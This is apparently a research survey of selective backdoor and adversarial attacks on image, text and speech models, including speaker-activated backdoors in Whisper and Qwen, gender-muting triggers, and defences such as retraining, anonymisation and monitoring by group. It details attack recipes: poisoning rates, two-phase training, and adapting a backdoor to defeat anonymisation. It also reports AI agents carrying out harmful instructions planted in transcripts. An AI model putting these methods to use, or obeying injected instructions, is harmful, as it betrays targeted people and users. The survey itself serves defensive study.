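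The hospital could use fine-pruning, which did better. Removing 30% of the neurons cut the final success rate from 94.8% to 76.6% and the accuracy gap from 14.6 to 5.7 points. Luo and Shu argue that an audit would typically flag a gap of 5.7 points, but the gap would appear only in an audit that used the trigger.

The starting gap of 14.6 points is only about half the gap in LLaVA's main results. If nearly 95% of women's images received the attacker's diagnosis, such a small gap means the model probably got most men's images wrong too. The defence tests therefore used a powerful but not very selective attack, and the results don't show how well the defences would work against the selective version.

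### How much access the attacker needs

For *TrojFair* and *BadFair*, the attacker only has to tamper with training data, without seeing the model. The main experiments poison a large share of that data. The toxicity experiment poisons 15% of the training set, or about 27,000 comments. With 1%, or about 1,800 comments, the success rate was still 82.2%, but the false-positive rate rose to 42.3%. A dataset's publisher could poison either amount, but an outside contributor would struggle to add that many comments unnoticed.

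The persistent attack requires complete control over the initial training. This is realistic if the attacker publishes the model, since public repositories accept uploads from almost anyone. The attacker doesn't need the victim's data or fine-tuning method, but must know the field, such as dermatology, and persuade someone to use the model.

Getting the trigger into the finished system is harder. The noise may change each pixel by up to 48 on the 0–255 scale, six times the limit for the photos used to plant stock tips, so people might well notice it. The trigger also includes text in the question, so in a hospital the attacker would have to alter both the images and the questions after the model was in use. Someone with that much access might be able to change the diagnoses directly.

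## Backdoors set off by one person's voice

The speaker-activated backdoors of Krčo and colleagues make a model misbehave when it hears one person's ordinary voice, so the target sets off the backdoor just by speaking. The persistent attack on medical models, by contrast, works only if someone adds the trigger after the hospital has installed the model. The gender attack on Qwen2-Audio also depended on the speaker's voice, but it needed a sound in front of every recording.

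### What the attacker controls

The attacker fine-tunes the model before the victim installs it. The attacker could be a dishonest provider, an employee, or someone who has broken into a later training stage. The attacker also needs public recordings of the target, which are easy to find for a politician, a chief executive or a journalist. After the fine-tuning, the attacker doesn't see or alter anything the model processes.

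Transcripts can't reveal what sets off the backdoor because they don't record the speaker's voice. If the target and a colleague both say "the meeting is on Tuesday", the correct transcript is the same for both, although the model's encoder still holds information about the voice. An investigator might notice strange outputs in the transcripts, but would have to go back to the recordings and sort the errors by speaker to find the pattern.

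### Earlier triggers made from voices, moods and rooms

Earlier audio backdoors also used qualities of speech as triggers, but someone usually had to produce those qualities on purpose. *VSVC* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used software to convert some training clips into another person's voice and mislabeled them. With less than 1% of the training data poisoned, the converted voice made four command-recognition models output the attacker's command about 97% of the time.

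*Fake the Real* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a backdoor of this kind also responds to the real person. New clips converted into the target's voice set it off between 92% and 99.8% of the time, but the target's own unconverted speech never did. The model had evidently learned to detect something about the conversion as well as the voice, so an attacker would have to run the voice-conversion software again for each attack.

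In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024) relabelled recordings in which actors already expressed a chosen emotion, so they needed no conversion. The relabelling made a speaker-identification model mistake anyone using that tone for one particular person. A speaker only has to adopt the tone to set off the backdoor, although Krčo and colleagues describe the attack as needing a conversion at the time of use. A neutral tone had the highest success rate, 98.9%. Many people speak that way by default, so such a backdoor would be hard to keep hidden.

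*Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a backdoor triggered by the echo of a particular room, and only for one chosen speaker or command. The attack succeeded more than 92% of the time against command recognition and more than 97% against speaker recognition, but the attacker has to enter the room and speak.

When the trigger is an everyday sound, the attacker doesn't need to be present. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (Xin, Lyu and Ma, 2023) used rain, whistles and birdsong as triggers, with success rates above 96%. But the attacker can't choose whom such a trigger affects. Software that removes background noise may also remove the trigger. *Hidden in the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three speech LLMs with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. The table gives average success rates.

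| Trigger | No defence | After software isolates the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 100% | 83.3% |
| Emotion | 100% | 76.3% |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 1.3% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% |

The filter almost eliminated the effect of the noise trigger but left most of the effect of speaking rate and emotion, which are part of the speech itself. Volume barely worked as a trigger. Lin and colleagues created these qualities by altering the audio, so their results don't show whether a person who naturally talks fast would set off the speaking-rate backdoor.

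More recent work still relies on altered audio. *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) converts the voice in only part of each utterance to make the change harder to detect. Krčo and colleagues therefore appear to have built the first backdoor triggered by a particular person's unmodified speech, as they claim.

### Training in two phases

Speech recognition models learn to produce the same transcript no matter who is talking, which works against a backdoor that depends on the speaker. Krčo and colleagues use the first phase of training to make differences between speakers more prominent inside the model. They continue training it on audiobook recordings by 251 readers with the combined loss

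$$L = L_{\text{transcription}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{speaker}}$$

where the second term is small when a temporary classifier, attached to the encoder, correctly identifies the reader. They then discard the classifier, which leaves a model with its original structure. Speech LLMs get a short task instead, in which they learn to answer a recording with a label for the speaker.

In the second phase, the model trains on the target's recordings paired with the attacker's chosen output, and on other people's recordings paired with normal transcripts. These two kinds of example serve the same purposes as the attack and preservation losses.

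The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the planted output was the phrase "I am hacked". The training used 20 minutes of speech in her voice, two of them real and the rest generated by voice-cloning software. All the success rates were measured on real recordings from other sessions. On Whisper-medium, training on the two real minutes alone gave a success rate of 72.6%, and adding the cloned speech raised it to 90.2%. Using four or six real minutes instead of two, with the same total, made almost no difference.

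### What the first phase adds

Krčo and colleagues compared this method with a single phase of equal length that used only the second kind of training. They tested both methods with the fixed phrase and with a subtler payload, in which the model transcribes the target's words but adds or removes a negation, so that "I didn't agree" becomes "I did agree". The word error rates are for audiobook recordings, on which the original Whisper-medium has a rate of 3.5%.

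| Payload | Training | Success rate | False-positive rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | One phase | 84.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Fixed phrase | Two phases | 83.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Negation | One phase | 12.6% | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| Negation | Two phases | 35.0% | 1.6% | 6.3% |

For the fixed phrase, the first phase doesn't make the backdoor more successful. It does make ordinary transcripts more accurate. The improvement in false positives is less certain, because 2.5% would be only two clips in a test set of 80, the size used elsewhere in the paper. (The two-phase success rate here is lower than the 90.2% in the main results, probably because the experiments used different test recordings.)

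For the negation payload, the first phase nearly tripled the success rate. This task is harder because the intended false output depends on what the target says, and only one or two words in each training example differ from the true transcript. The paper is inconsistent about whether the first phase also reduced false positives. Its text gives a rate of 1.6% with and without the first phase, but its table gives 4.0% without it, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

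A 35% success rate is enough to do damage. If each statement had an independent 35% chance of being reversed, there would be about a 99% chance of at least one reversal in ten statements, and each reversed statement would look like a normal sentence. But the backdoor also makes transcripts worse for everyone. On the FLEURS benchmark, the word error rate rose from 6.7% to 19.7%, or about one error in every five words, which a regular user would probably notice.

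Krčo and colleagues also found that when a backdoored model added a harmful instruction to the target's transcripts, AI agents that received those transcripts often carried it out.

The first phase of training made the target speaker's identity more prominent in the encoder's vectors. Along the direction in which those vectors varied most, the target's identity accounted for 72% of the variation after two-phase training and less than 1% after one-phase training. The information was available in both cases, since a simple classifier could tell the target from other speakers with about 98% accuracy after either kind of training.

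The next test used 16 clips on which the two-phase model produced the planted phrase and the one-phase model didn't. Copying the internal values of one late encoder layer from the two-phase model into the one-phase model made it produce the phrase on 12 of them. The encoder's output therefore largely determines whether the backdoor acts on these clips. The test doesn't isolate speaker identity, though, because the copied values contain everything the layer has computed about the recording.

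*Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) also found that the encoder of a speech LLM can carry a backdoor, using typewriter clicks as the trigger. The model gave the attacker's transcript 95.9% of the time when only the encoder had been exposed to poisoned training, and never when only the language model had been.

### Results by model and target

The false-positive rates in this table are for the backdoors that target Dench. The interviews and her recordings both come from the VoxCeleb2 collection.

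| Model | Success rate: Dench | Success rate: average of four other actors | False-positive rate: interviews | False-positive rate: FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 59.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 61.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 32.0% | 3.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 20.5% | 3.8% | 19.5% |

Whisper-medium and Parakeet, a speech recogniser from NVIDIA, combine high success with few false positives. But success depends heavily on the target. Every model did much worse on the other four actors than on Dench, and two further speech LLMs, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral, averaged below 20% on them. Only Whisper-large's success rate stayed high, at 86.8%. Krčo and colleagues don't explain why Dench is easier to target, but they used her voice for most of their other experiments, so their settings may suit it.

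Results also varied widely between training runs. Whisper-medium's three runs averaged 90.2% with a standard deviation of 14.3 points, so one must have scored about 74% and the other two at least 96%, since no run can exceed 100%. When Krčo and colleagues limited the test recordings to telephone frequencies, the average fell to 53.2% and the standard deviation rose to 49 points, so one run almost always worked and another almost never did. Background noise lowered the average only to 81.4%, and echo to 83.5%. The variation between runs is less of an obstacle than it looks, because an attacker can train several versions and release the best one.

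The Qwen models were much less selective on FLEURS, where people read sentences aloud, than on interviews. The planted phrase explains nearly all of the added errors in their transcripts. When "I am hacked" replaces a whole sentence, almost every word is wrong. If that happens to 26.1% of recordings and the rest keep the 3B model's usual error rate of 5.9%, the overall rate should be about 30%, close to the measured 30.9%.

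Krčo and colleagues suggest that the written prompt weakens the backdoor's dependence on the voice, and that the second phase overwrites some of what the model learned earlier. Unfamiliar recordings can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model's false-positive rate was only 4.3% on speeches from the European Parliament, which were also absent from the backdoor training. The rate for FLEURS also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25.4 points.

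People who sound like the target are more likely to trigger the backdoor by mistake. For each target, Krčo and colleagues tested 20 clips from each of the 16 speakers with the most similar voices. On Whisper-medium, the false-positive rate in this group was 2.8% for the Dench backdoor and 10.9% for one targeting Naomi Watts. Similarity to the target's voice doesn't fully predict who is affected, though, and the errors can fall on very few people. In a test of the Dench backdoor on Whisper-large with speakers who shared her accent, all 22 false positives came from two people, which was more than half of their 40 clips.

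### When the target speaks one utterance in 1,000

Suppose a transcription service processes 100,000 utterances, 100 of them from the target. The table shows how many false positives to expect among the other 99,900 at three of the measured false-positive rates.

| Model and source of the false-positive rate | False-positive rate | Target's utterances affected | Other utterances affected | Target's share of all affected |
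|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, interviews | 1.7% | 90 | 1,698 | 5.0% |
| Parakeet, parliamentary speeches | 0.11% | 97 | 110 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, FLEURS | 26.1% | 77 | 26,074 | 0.3% |

With Whisper-medium, 19 of every 20 planted phrases would go to people other than the target. Even with Parakeet, the backdoor would affect slightly more utterances from other people than from the target.

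The Whisper-medium row rests on very little data. Its average of 1.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points on 80 clips, is consistent with four false positives in one run and none in the other two. A result of zero on 80 clips also doesn't show that a backdoor is selective enough for a large service, because a backdoor with a true false-positive rate of 3% would produce no false positives in about one such test in eleven.

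If the attacker instead compromises a dictation tool on the target's own computer, and the target speaks half of the utterances, the Whisper-medium rates imply that 98% of the planted phrases appear in the target's transcripts.

### Retraining and disguising the voice

Krčo and colleagues tested whether further training on clean data removes the backdoor. The table shows the success rate for two of the actors before and after this training.

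| Model and target | Before | After parliamentary speeches | After interviews without the target | After interviews with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

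On Whisper-medium, training on clean data removed or nearly removed the backdoor, whatever clean data the researchers used. They list this as the attack's main limitation and write that it "does not survive" such training. That claim is too strong for Qwen, where the backdoor reliably disappeared only when the new data included the target's voice with correct transcripts. A company that doesn't know who the target is can't ensure that its data includes that voice. Unlike the persistent attack on medical models, the method includes nothing to help the backdoor last.

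The other defence is to disguise every voice before the recording reaches the model. One anonymisation method shifts the resonances that make a voice recognisable but keeps its rhythm and intonation. It cut the attack's success rate to between 3% and 13% for the same two actors and models. Another method transcribes the speech and generates a new recording in a different voice, which reduced the success rate almost to zero.

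An attacker who expects this defence can add anonymised recordings of the target to the second phase of training. This raised the success rate on anonymised speech to 74–99% for the first method and 53–91% for the second.

In seven of the eight tests, the adapted backdoor worked better on disguised speech than the original had on the target's natural voice. This may be because the model had partly learned to respond to the sound of the anonymisation software. If so, the backdoor might also act on anyone else whose speech passed through the same software, and it would no longer be selective. Krčo and colleagues report no false-positive rates for this test.

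## How one fixed signal can affect some inputs and spare others

A selective trigger is the same for every input, so any difference in outcome must come from how the model combines the trigger with the rest of the input. Very simple models are a useful starting point because they hardly combine the two.

### What a linear model allows

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. It assigns the input x to one class if the score w·x+b is above zero and to the other class if it is below. Adding a perturbation δ gives

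$$w\cdot(x+\delta)+b=(w\cdot x+b)+w\cdot\delta$$

The last term doesn't contain x, so the perturbation moves every score by the same amount. If it lowers scores by 2, an input that scored 1.5 changes class and one that scored 6 doesn't. The attacker can select inputs only by how close they are to the boundary.

That can look like selection by attribute. If most women's recordings score between 0 and 2 and most men's score above 2, the perturbation mainly affects women. But the attacker can't build a version that affects only men, because a shift large enough to move men's recordings across the boundary would also move nearly all the women's.

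The gender attacks on Qwen2-Audio can't work by having each segment raise the end token's score, relative to the best alternative, by its own fixed amount in every recording. If they did, the mute-men segment would have to produce the larger shift, because it silenced 71.2% of men and the mute-women segment silenced only 14.7%. It would then also silence at least as many women as the mute-women segment, which silenced 92.2%, but in the experiment by Ma and colleagues it silenced only 0.3% of women.

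With more than two classes, a linear model gives the attacker more options. A perturbation could lower the "airliner" score by the same amount on every picture, which would change the result only for pictures the classifier would otherwise have labelled as airliners. An attack on one class may therefore work without the trigger interacting with the picture in any special way, provided the attacker can lower one score without changing the others. A similar attack might work for language, since French and English transcripts mostly begin with different tokens. The gender attack can't work this way, because men and women use the same words.

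### A unit that needs both conditions

Neural networks can do more than linear models because they contain nonlinear steps. A common one is the ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a single unit could compute ReLU(g + t − 1.5), where g is 1 if the speaker is a woman and t is 1 if the trigger is present.

| Attribute g | Trigger t | g + t − 1.5 | Output |
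|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the next layer multiplies this output by 10 and adds it to the end token's score, the trigger raises that score by 5 for women and leaves it unchanged for men. Without the trigger, the unit's output is the same for both groups.

An attacker with a frozen model can't change the 1.5 or the 10 and can only look for a sound that produces a high t, so the model must already contain interactions of this kind. Ordinary training encourages them. For example, the same vowel has different frequencies in different voices, so a speech model has to interpret a sound partly in relation to the voice around it. In a vision-language model, attention multiplies a vector from the text by a vector from the picture, so the influence of an altered photo can depend on the question. Dobre and colleagues found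 that blocking attention to the photo removes the planted answer, which fits this explanation.

Nobody appears to have located the units responsible for the selective effect in Qwen2-Audio. A real network would probably spread the interaction over many units, and the single-unit example shows only that one can be enough to produce the effect.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the interaction into the weights. The speaker-activated backdoor is simpler because it has no added trigger, so a unit like ReLU(g − 0.5), where g represents the target's voice, would be enough. The two training phases of Krčo and colleagues roughly correspond to making g large and then attaching an output to it. After the first phase, before the model has seen the planted phrase, the target's speech already forms a separate cluster in the last third of the encoder. Copying the values of any single encoder layer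 from layer 7 onward out of the one-phase model and into the two-phase model disables the backdoor, so the backdoor depends on encoder values that one-phase training doesn't produce.

### Why the spared inputs need their own term

Suppose an attacker computes a trigger using only recordings of women. Every example has g=1, so a unit that computes ReLU(t − 0.5) gives the same outputs as the selective one, 0 without the trigger and 0.5 with it. The two units differ only when a man's recording carries the trigger, where the selective unit outputs 0 and the other outputs 0.5. The attacker's data contains no such recordings, so it gives the search no basis for favoring the selective unit.

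Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on target classes alone also damage other classes, but they did not give a theoretical explanation. The one-unit example suggests one, and it applies beyond image classes. Benz and colleagues designed a perturbation to move one ImageNet class into a sink class, but without a preservation term it also moved 74.5% of other pictures into the sink class. When Xue and colleagues poisoned only comments about one religious group, the false-positive rate was 97.4%. Schlarmann and Hein's altered photos caused the attack's message to appear in unrelated answers more often when the search had no term for a normal answer.

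A backdoor can also be made selective by training on correctly labelled non-target examples that contain the trigger. Clean examples can't replace them. Most of the comments in the *BadFair* training set had no trigger, including many from other groups, yet the backdoor still worked regardless of group. Those comments all have t=0 in the unit, where the selective and unselective versions give the same output. Luo and Shu include the correct classification of triggered non-target examples directly in their loss.

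Adding the term usually lowers the attack's success rate. The drop was 18 percentage points for *BadFair* before Xue and colleagues optimised the trigger, but only two or three for the traffic-sign backdoor of Tang and colleagues. In *CD-UAP*, the term barely helped until Zhang and colleagues also bounded the attack loss.

Some attacks on vision-language models spare unrelated questions without any such term, probably because a search that uses few questions finds a signal that depends on details of their wording. The attacker doesn't control this selectivity.

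### Gender and language inside speech models

If the model is frozen, its internal vectors must already encode the g in the example. Researchers look for such information with probes, which are simple classifiers, usually linear, trained on those vectors without changing the model. If a probe can predict the speaker's gender from the vectors at some layer, gender is decodable at that layer.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, probed the Whisper-large-v3 encoder, which Qwen2-Audio also uses. Their best probe identified gender in 94.6% of 500 audiobook recordings, while Qwen2-Audio was right 87.8% of the time when asked. The encoder's vectors therefore hold more information about gender than the model's answers reveal, so an attack might select inputs by gender more accurately than those answers suggest.

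Gender is also easy to decode from other encoders. Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, probed 24 of them and got higher peak scores for gender than for accent, pitch and other acoustic features, speech sounds or utterance length. In the Whisper models, gender was most decodable between 28% and 41% of the way through the encoder, and accent between 58% and 75%. For Whisper-large-v3, this puts the gender peak around layer 13 of 32, whereas Glazer and colleagues found it at layer 25. The two studies used different recordings, and if accuracy stays high across many layers, a tiny difference in accuracy can move the peak a long way. An attacker would therefore learn little from either number about which layers encode gender.

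Speaker identity seems to fade sooner. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reports that identity is most decodable at layer 6 and then declines sharply, while the speaker's recorded sex remains strongly decodable through the final layer. The model is a different kind from Whisper, but this contrast may help explain why a training phase that strengthened speaker identity helped Krčo and colleagues, while the gender attack needed no model training.

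Language is harder to study because recordings in different languages often differ in other ways. In *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis*, Kahali, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a probe on the Whisper-small encoder that separated English from German almost perfectly. But the English recordings were short medical phrases from many speakers, and the German ones came from operating physicians during procedures at one hospital. Kahali and colleagues acknowledge that the probe could have been detecting the room or the microphone rather than the language. Whisper's encoder does carry such information, since Glazer and colleagues found that a probe could tell clean recordings from difficult ones 90.0% of the time.

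In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) avoided this problem by synthesising speech in five languages with a single voice. For each language, they identified the 1,000 neurons in Qwen2-Audio that best distinguished it from the others, once using speech and once using text. Between 45% and 47% of these neurons were shared between speech and text, and the overlap was always within the same language. Qwen2-Audio therefore seems to represent which language it is processing, not only how that language sounds.

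Other work suggests that differences between languages become less prominent as speech passes through the model. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) finds that the final encoder layer's vectors line up more by meaning. According to *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025), models with a Whisper encoder, including Qwen2-Audio, form internal representations that mostly resemble an English translation, whatever the input language. In the language attack, speakers of both languages read the same sentences, so a representation based on meaning would make the two groups look alike. This might be why Ma and colleagues could select by gender with a quiet segment but mostly needed a loud one to select by language. Some difference between languages remains, though. In *Adapting Where It Matters*, Xiao, Holden and Dang (2026) could identify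 the language from the decoder of Whisper-large-v2 almost 100% of the time in the early and late layers and about 93% of the time in the middle.

### Decodable information may go unused

A probe shows that information is present in a form a simple classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it to produce its output.

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example in Qwen2-Audio, where information about speaking style reached the last layers but made almost no difference to the answer. The recordings contained the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad and whispered. A probe identified the style about 82% of the time in the encoder and 78–80% of the time throughout the language model. When the model was asked to describe the tone, its answers matched the style only 19.7% of the time, against 14.3% for guessing.

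In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) changed the representation itself. They first confirmed that gender is highly decodable in three speech encoders, including Whisper-medium. They then added a fixed vector to one layer to push recordings of one gender towards the other. In one test on Whisper, the share of recordings that the next layer's probe assigned to the other gender rose from 5.5% to 99.9%, but the word error rate improved by only 0.24 percentage points. In Wav2Vec2, an equally large shift slightly raised the error rate.

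Bourrel and colleagues used no trigger, so their experiment doesn't test whether gender determines who goes silent in the attack on Qwen2-Audio. An attribute can have no effect on normal transcripts and still determine what happens once the trigger is present. In the one-unit example, changing g from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0 when t=0, even though g matters when the trigger is on.

Sometimes a model uses the information that a probe can decode from it. French, Italian and Spanish often mark the speaker's gender in words such as "born", so a system translating from English has to choose a form. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) compared three such systems in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*. When the speaker was a woman, the system in which gender was most decodable chose the right form for 78.5% of these words. The system in which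 it was least decodable got only 14.3% right because it defaulted to masculine forms. Probe scores and translation accuracy were almost perfectly correlated across the three languages, although nine points from three systems are weak evidence for a general rule. Nakai and colleagues provide direct causal evidence for language. They changed the output language of another model, SeamlessM4T, by overwriting the values of language-selective neurons.

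In two of the systems Fucci and colleagues tested, an adapter connects a speech encoder to a translation model, and gender was much less decodable after the adapter than before it. A gender attack on such a model might have to exploit an interaction inside the encoder, because the later layers would have little information about gender left to combine with the trigger. Qwen2-Audio's adapter seems to remove less information, at least about speaking style, which Koduru and colleagues could still decode after the adapter.

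### The cases side by side

The table lists the main attacks. "Weights" means the attacker computes a trigger for a frozen model. Where a study has no false-positive rate, the last column gives the nearest equivalent.

| Attack | Condition | Access needed | Effect | Success rate | False-positive rate or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mute women | Female voice | Weights | Blank transcript | 92.2% | 14.7% |
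| Ma and colleagues, mute men | Male voice | Weights | Blank transcript | 71.2% | 0.3% |
| Ma and colleagues, four language attacks | Language spoken | Weights | Blank transcript | 62.1–92.6% | 0.0–2.6% |
| Metzen and colleagues | Pixel shows a person | Weights | Person relabelled as background | 92% of pixels | 14% of background pixels change |
| Zolfi and colleagues | Stop sign in view | Weights | Stop sign missed | 42.3% | 21.5% of other objects missed |
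| Zhang and colleagues, *CD-UAP* | Picture of an aircraft | Weights | Any wrong label | Accuracy falls 78.7 points | Accuracy falls 16.1 points |
| Benz and colleagues, traffic signs | One class of sign | Weights | One chosen wrong label | 86.7% | 1.2% |
| Benz and colleagues, ImageNet | One class of picture | Weights | One chosen wrong label | 76.2% | 17.6% |
| Lu and colleagues, border | Chosen word in the question | Weights | Planted answer | 89.5% | Other answers score 73.1 out of 100 for similarity |
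| Schlarmann and Hein | Question on a chosen topic | Weights | Planted recommendation | Varies by model, topic and length | Leaks count as failures |
| Bai and colleagues | Private question | Weights | "Unknown" | 93.0% | 7.6% of harmless answers change |
| Tang and colleagues | One class of sign, plus a trigger | Training data | One chosen wrong label | 96–98% | 4.7% |
| *BadFair* | Comment about one group, plus a trigger | Training data | Toxic comment passes as harmless | 91.1% | 21.8% |
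| *TrojFair*, faces | Photo of a woman, plus a trigger | Training data | Wrong age group | 97.1% | 22.1% |
| Luo and Shu, after two rounds of fine-tuning | Skin image of a woman, plus a trigger | Initial training | False diagnosis | Accuracy falls 33.8 points | Accuracy falls 2.3 points |
| Krčo and colleagues, Whisper-medium | One person's voice | Fine-tuning | Planted phrase | 90.2% | 1.7% |

The figures in the last two columns can't be used to rank the attacks, because they measure different things, such as blank transcripts, mislabelled pixels and drops in accuracy. An accuracy drop includes errors of every kind, while the false-positive rate of a sink-class attack leaves out pictures that move to a wrong class other than the sink. The mute-Chinese segment has a false-positive rate of zero, but it nearly tripled the error rate on English speech.

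Some figures, such as the one for *BadFair*, may also include mistakes unrelated to the attack. But a model hardly ever outputs "I am hacked" by accident, so nearly all the speaker backdoor's false positives come from the attack.

The tests also differ in difficulty. The speaker backdoor, for example, has a higher false-positive rate on voices similar to the target's. The attackers also had different limits on how loud or visible the trigger could be. A fair ranking would need the same model, groups and limit, and would still depend on how much the attacker cares about being noticed.

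### What makes selection harder

It is harder to confine a signal's effect to a target group that resembles the rest of the inputs. If two voices produce nearly the same internal vectors, a unit that responds to one will tend to respond to the other. When Krčo and colleagues moved from Whisper-medium to Whisper-large, the success rate of the backdoor for Judi Dench rose from 90.2% to 99.5%, but the false-positive rate among the most similar speakers rose from 2.8% to 7.2%. Similarity doesn't fully explain false positives, since the backdoor for another actor, Michael Sheen, produced almost none on any size of Whisper, even among similar voices.

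Which group is attacked can matter more than how similar the two groups are. Zhang and colleagues split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two halves, the first with aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and the second with dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Close relatives such as cats and dogs therefore fall on opposite sides. On VGG16, attacking the first half lowered accuracy by 75.0 points there and by 7.4 points on the second. Attacking the second half lowered accuracy there by the same 75.0 points, but by 17.6 points on the first. The two groups are equally similar in both cases, so similarity can't explain the difference. The language attacks show the same pattern. English was affected far more when it was the language to be spared than French or Chinese were.

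A varied target group creates a different problem, because one trigger has to work through what its members have in common, which may not be much. This probably explains much of the gap in the table between Benz and colleagues' results for traffic signs, which vary little within a class, and their results for ImageNet. But the *CD-UAP* attack on rackets, radiators and radios showed that variety doesn't always make an attack less effective.

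The third obstacle is an attribute that the model represents weakly. In the one-unit example, suppose g is 0.6 for the target group and 0.4 for everyone else, instead of 1 and 0. With t=1, the unit outputs 0.1 for the target group, a fifth of its earlier value, and 0 for the rest. Strengthening the trigger to t=2 raises the outputs to 1.1 and 0.9, so the attack affects both groups almost equally. The gap between them can never exceed 0.2. A weak attribute also needs a stronger trigger to produce any output, since t has to pass 0.9 here, compared with 0.5 when g is 1. Ma and colleagues saw this pattern when they made the language segments quieter, though it doesn't prove that weak representation was the cause.

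Probes give a rough idea of which attributes might be hard to target selectively. Bourrel and colleagues probed Whisper-medium and measured macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights each group equally. Their best scores were 0.94 for gender (guessing would give about 0.5), 0.70 for five groups of English accents (about 0.19) and 0.40 for five age groups (about 0.20). On this evidence, an attack that silenced only teenagers should be much harder to build than one that silenced only women. The evidence on accent is less clear, because a probe by Glazer and colleagues distinguished four accents with 97.0% accuracy in a larger Whisper model.

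These scores can't establish whether a selective attack will work. A linear probe may miss information that the network combines in more complicated ways, and a trigger can change the vectors that the probe takes as input. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model contains an interaction that a short sound or a faint pattern can exploit. The only reliable test is to compute the attack and measure its effect on both groups.

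## Detecting and defending against selective attacks

A defender can look for a selective attack before releasing a model, when there is plenty of time but the defender usually doesn't have the trigger. The defender can also look while people are using the model, when some requests contain the trigger but nothing marks them.

Tests before release rarely reveal a backdoor with an added trigger because, as with fairness tests, the test data is unlikely to contain the trigger. A backdoor that responds to one person's voice could activate during a test, but only if the recordings include that person speaking. An attack on a frozen model doesn't change the weights, so testers can only generate similar attacks and measure how much they affect each group.

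Results by group are useful even for attacks that aren't designed to be selective. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, one perturbation cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.9% to 20.9%, but accuracy on birds didn't fall, which the average alone doesn't show. Besides the success and false-positive rates, a useful report on a selective attack gives the change in ordinary accuracy for each group. It also gives the number of people in each group, since a few unusual voices can account for most of the errors.

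### Blank transcripts in a service's traffic

Suppose a transcription service receives 1,000 requests, 10% from women and the rest from men. An attacker has added Ma and colleagues' mute-women segment to 2% of the requests from each group. The segment blanks 92.2% of the women's recordings it is added to and 14.7% of the men's.

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
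| Requests with the segment | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Expected blank transcripts | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Blank rate | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

An operator who looks only at the total sees more than 99% of requests succeed. The failure rate for women is six times the rate for men, but the operator can see this only by measuring the two groups separately.

Real services also return blanks for ordinary reasons, such as recordings with no speech. If that happens to 2% of requests in both groups, the attack raises the total from 2.0% to 2.4%, which could look like normal variation. The rates by group are 3.8% for women and 2.3% for men. Some groups may always have more blanks than others, so the operator should also compare each group with its own past rate.

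A thousand requests are too few for this comparison. Even with no ordinary blanks, there is about a 16% chance that no woman in the example gets a blank transcript. After 10,000 requests, the operator would expect about 18 blanks among 1,000 women and 26 among 9,000 men. If the segment affected everyone equally, women would account for only four or five of these 44 blanks.

As an attack becomes more selective, it gets harder to detect from the overall rate of blank responses but easier to detect by comparing groups. If men made 10% of requests, only 0.15% of all requests would come back blank with the mute-men segment. The rate would be 1.4% for men and 0.006% for women, a ratio of more than 200.

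### Sorting users into groups

An operator who monitors by group has to know which group each user belongs to. Inferring gender from a voice creates a record of something the user may not have chosen to disclose, and a user's language can hint at nationality or ethnicity. The inferred gender will also be wrong for some people, particularly those whose voices are unusual for their gender.

Errors also weaken the monitoring. If Qwen2-Audio's 92.7% accuracy at identifying gender applied equally to men and women, about 41% of the speakers it labelled as women in the example would be men. The blank rates would be 1.2% for speakers labelled as women and 0.3% for those labelled as men, so the ratio would fall from about six to about four. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the attack. If the segment mainly silences men whom the model mistakes for women, the gap could widen instead.

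An operator would normally identify a recording's language from its transcript, but a blank transcript has no words to identify it from. The service would need to identify the language from the audio or rely on the user's settings.

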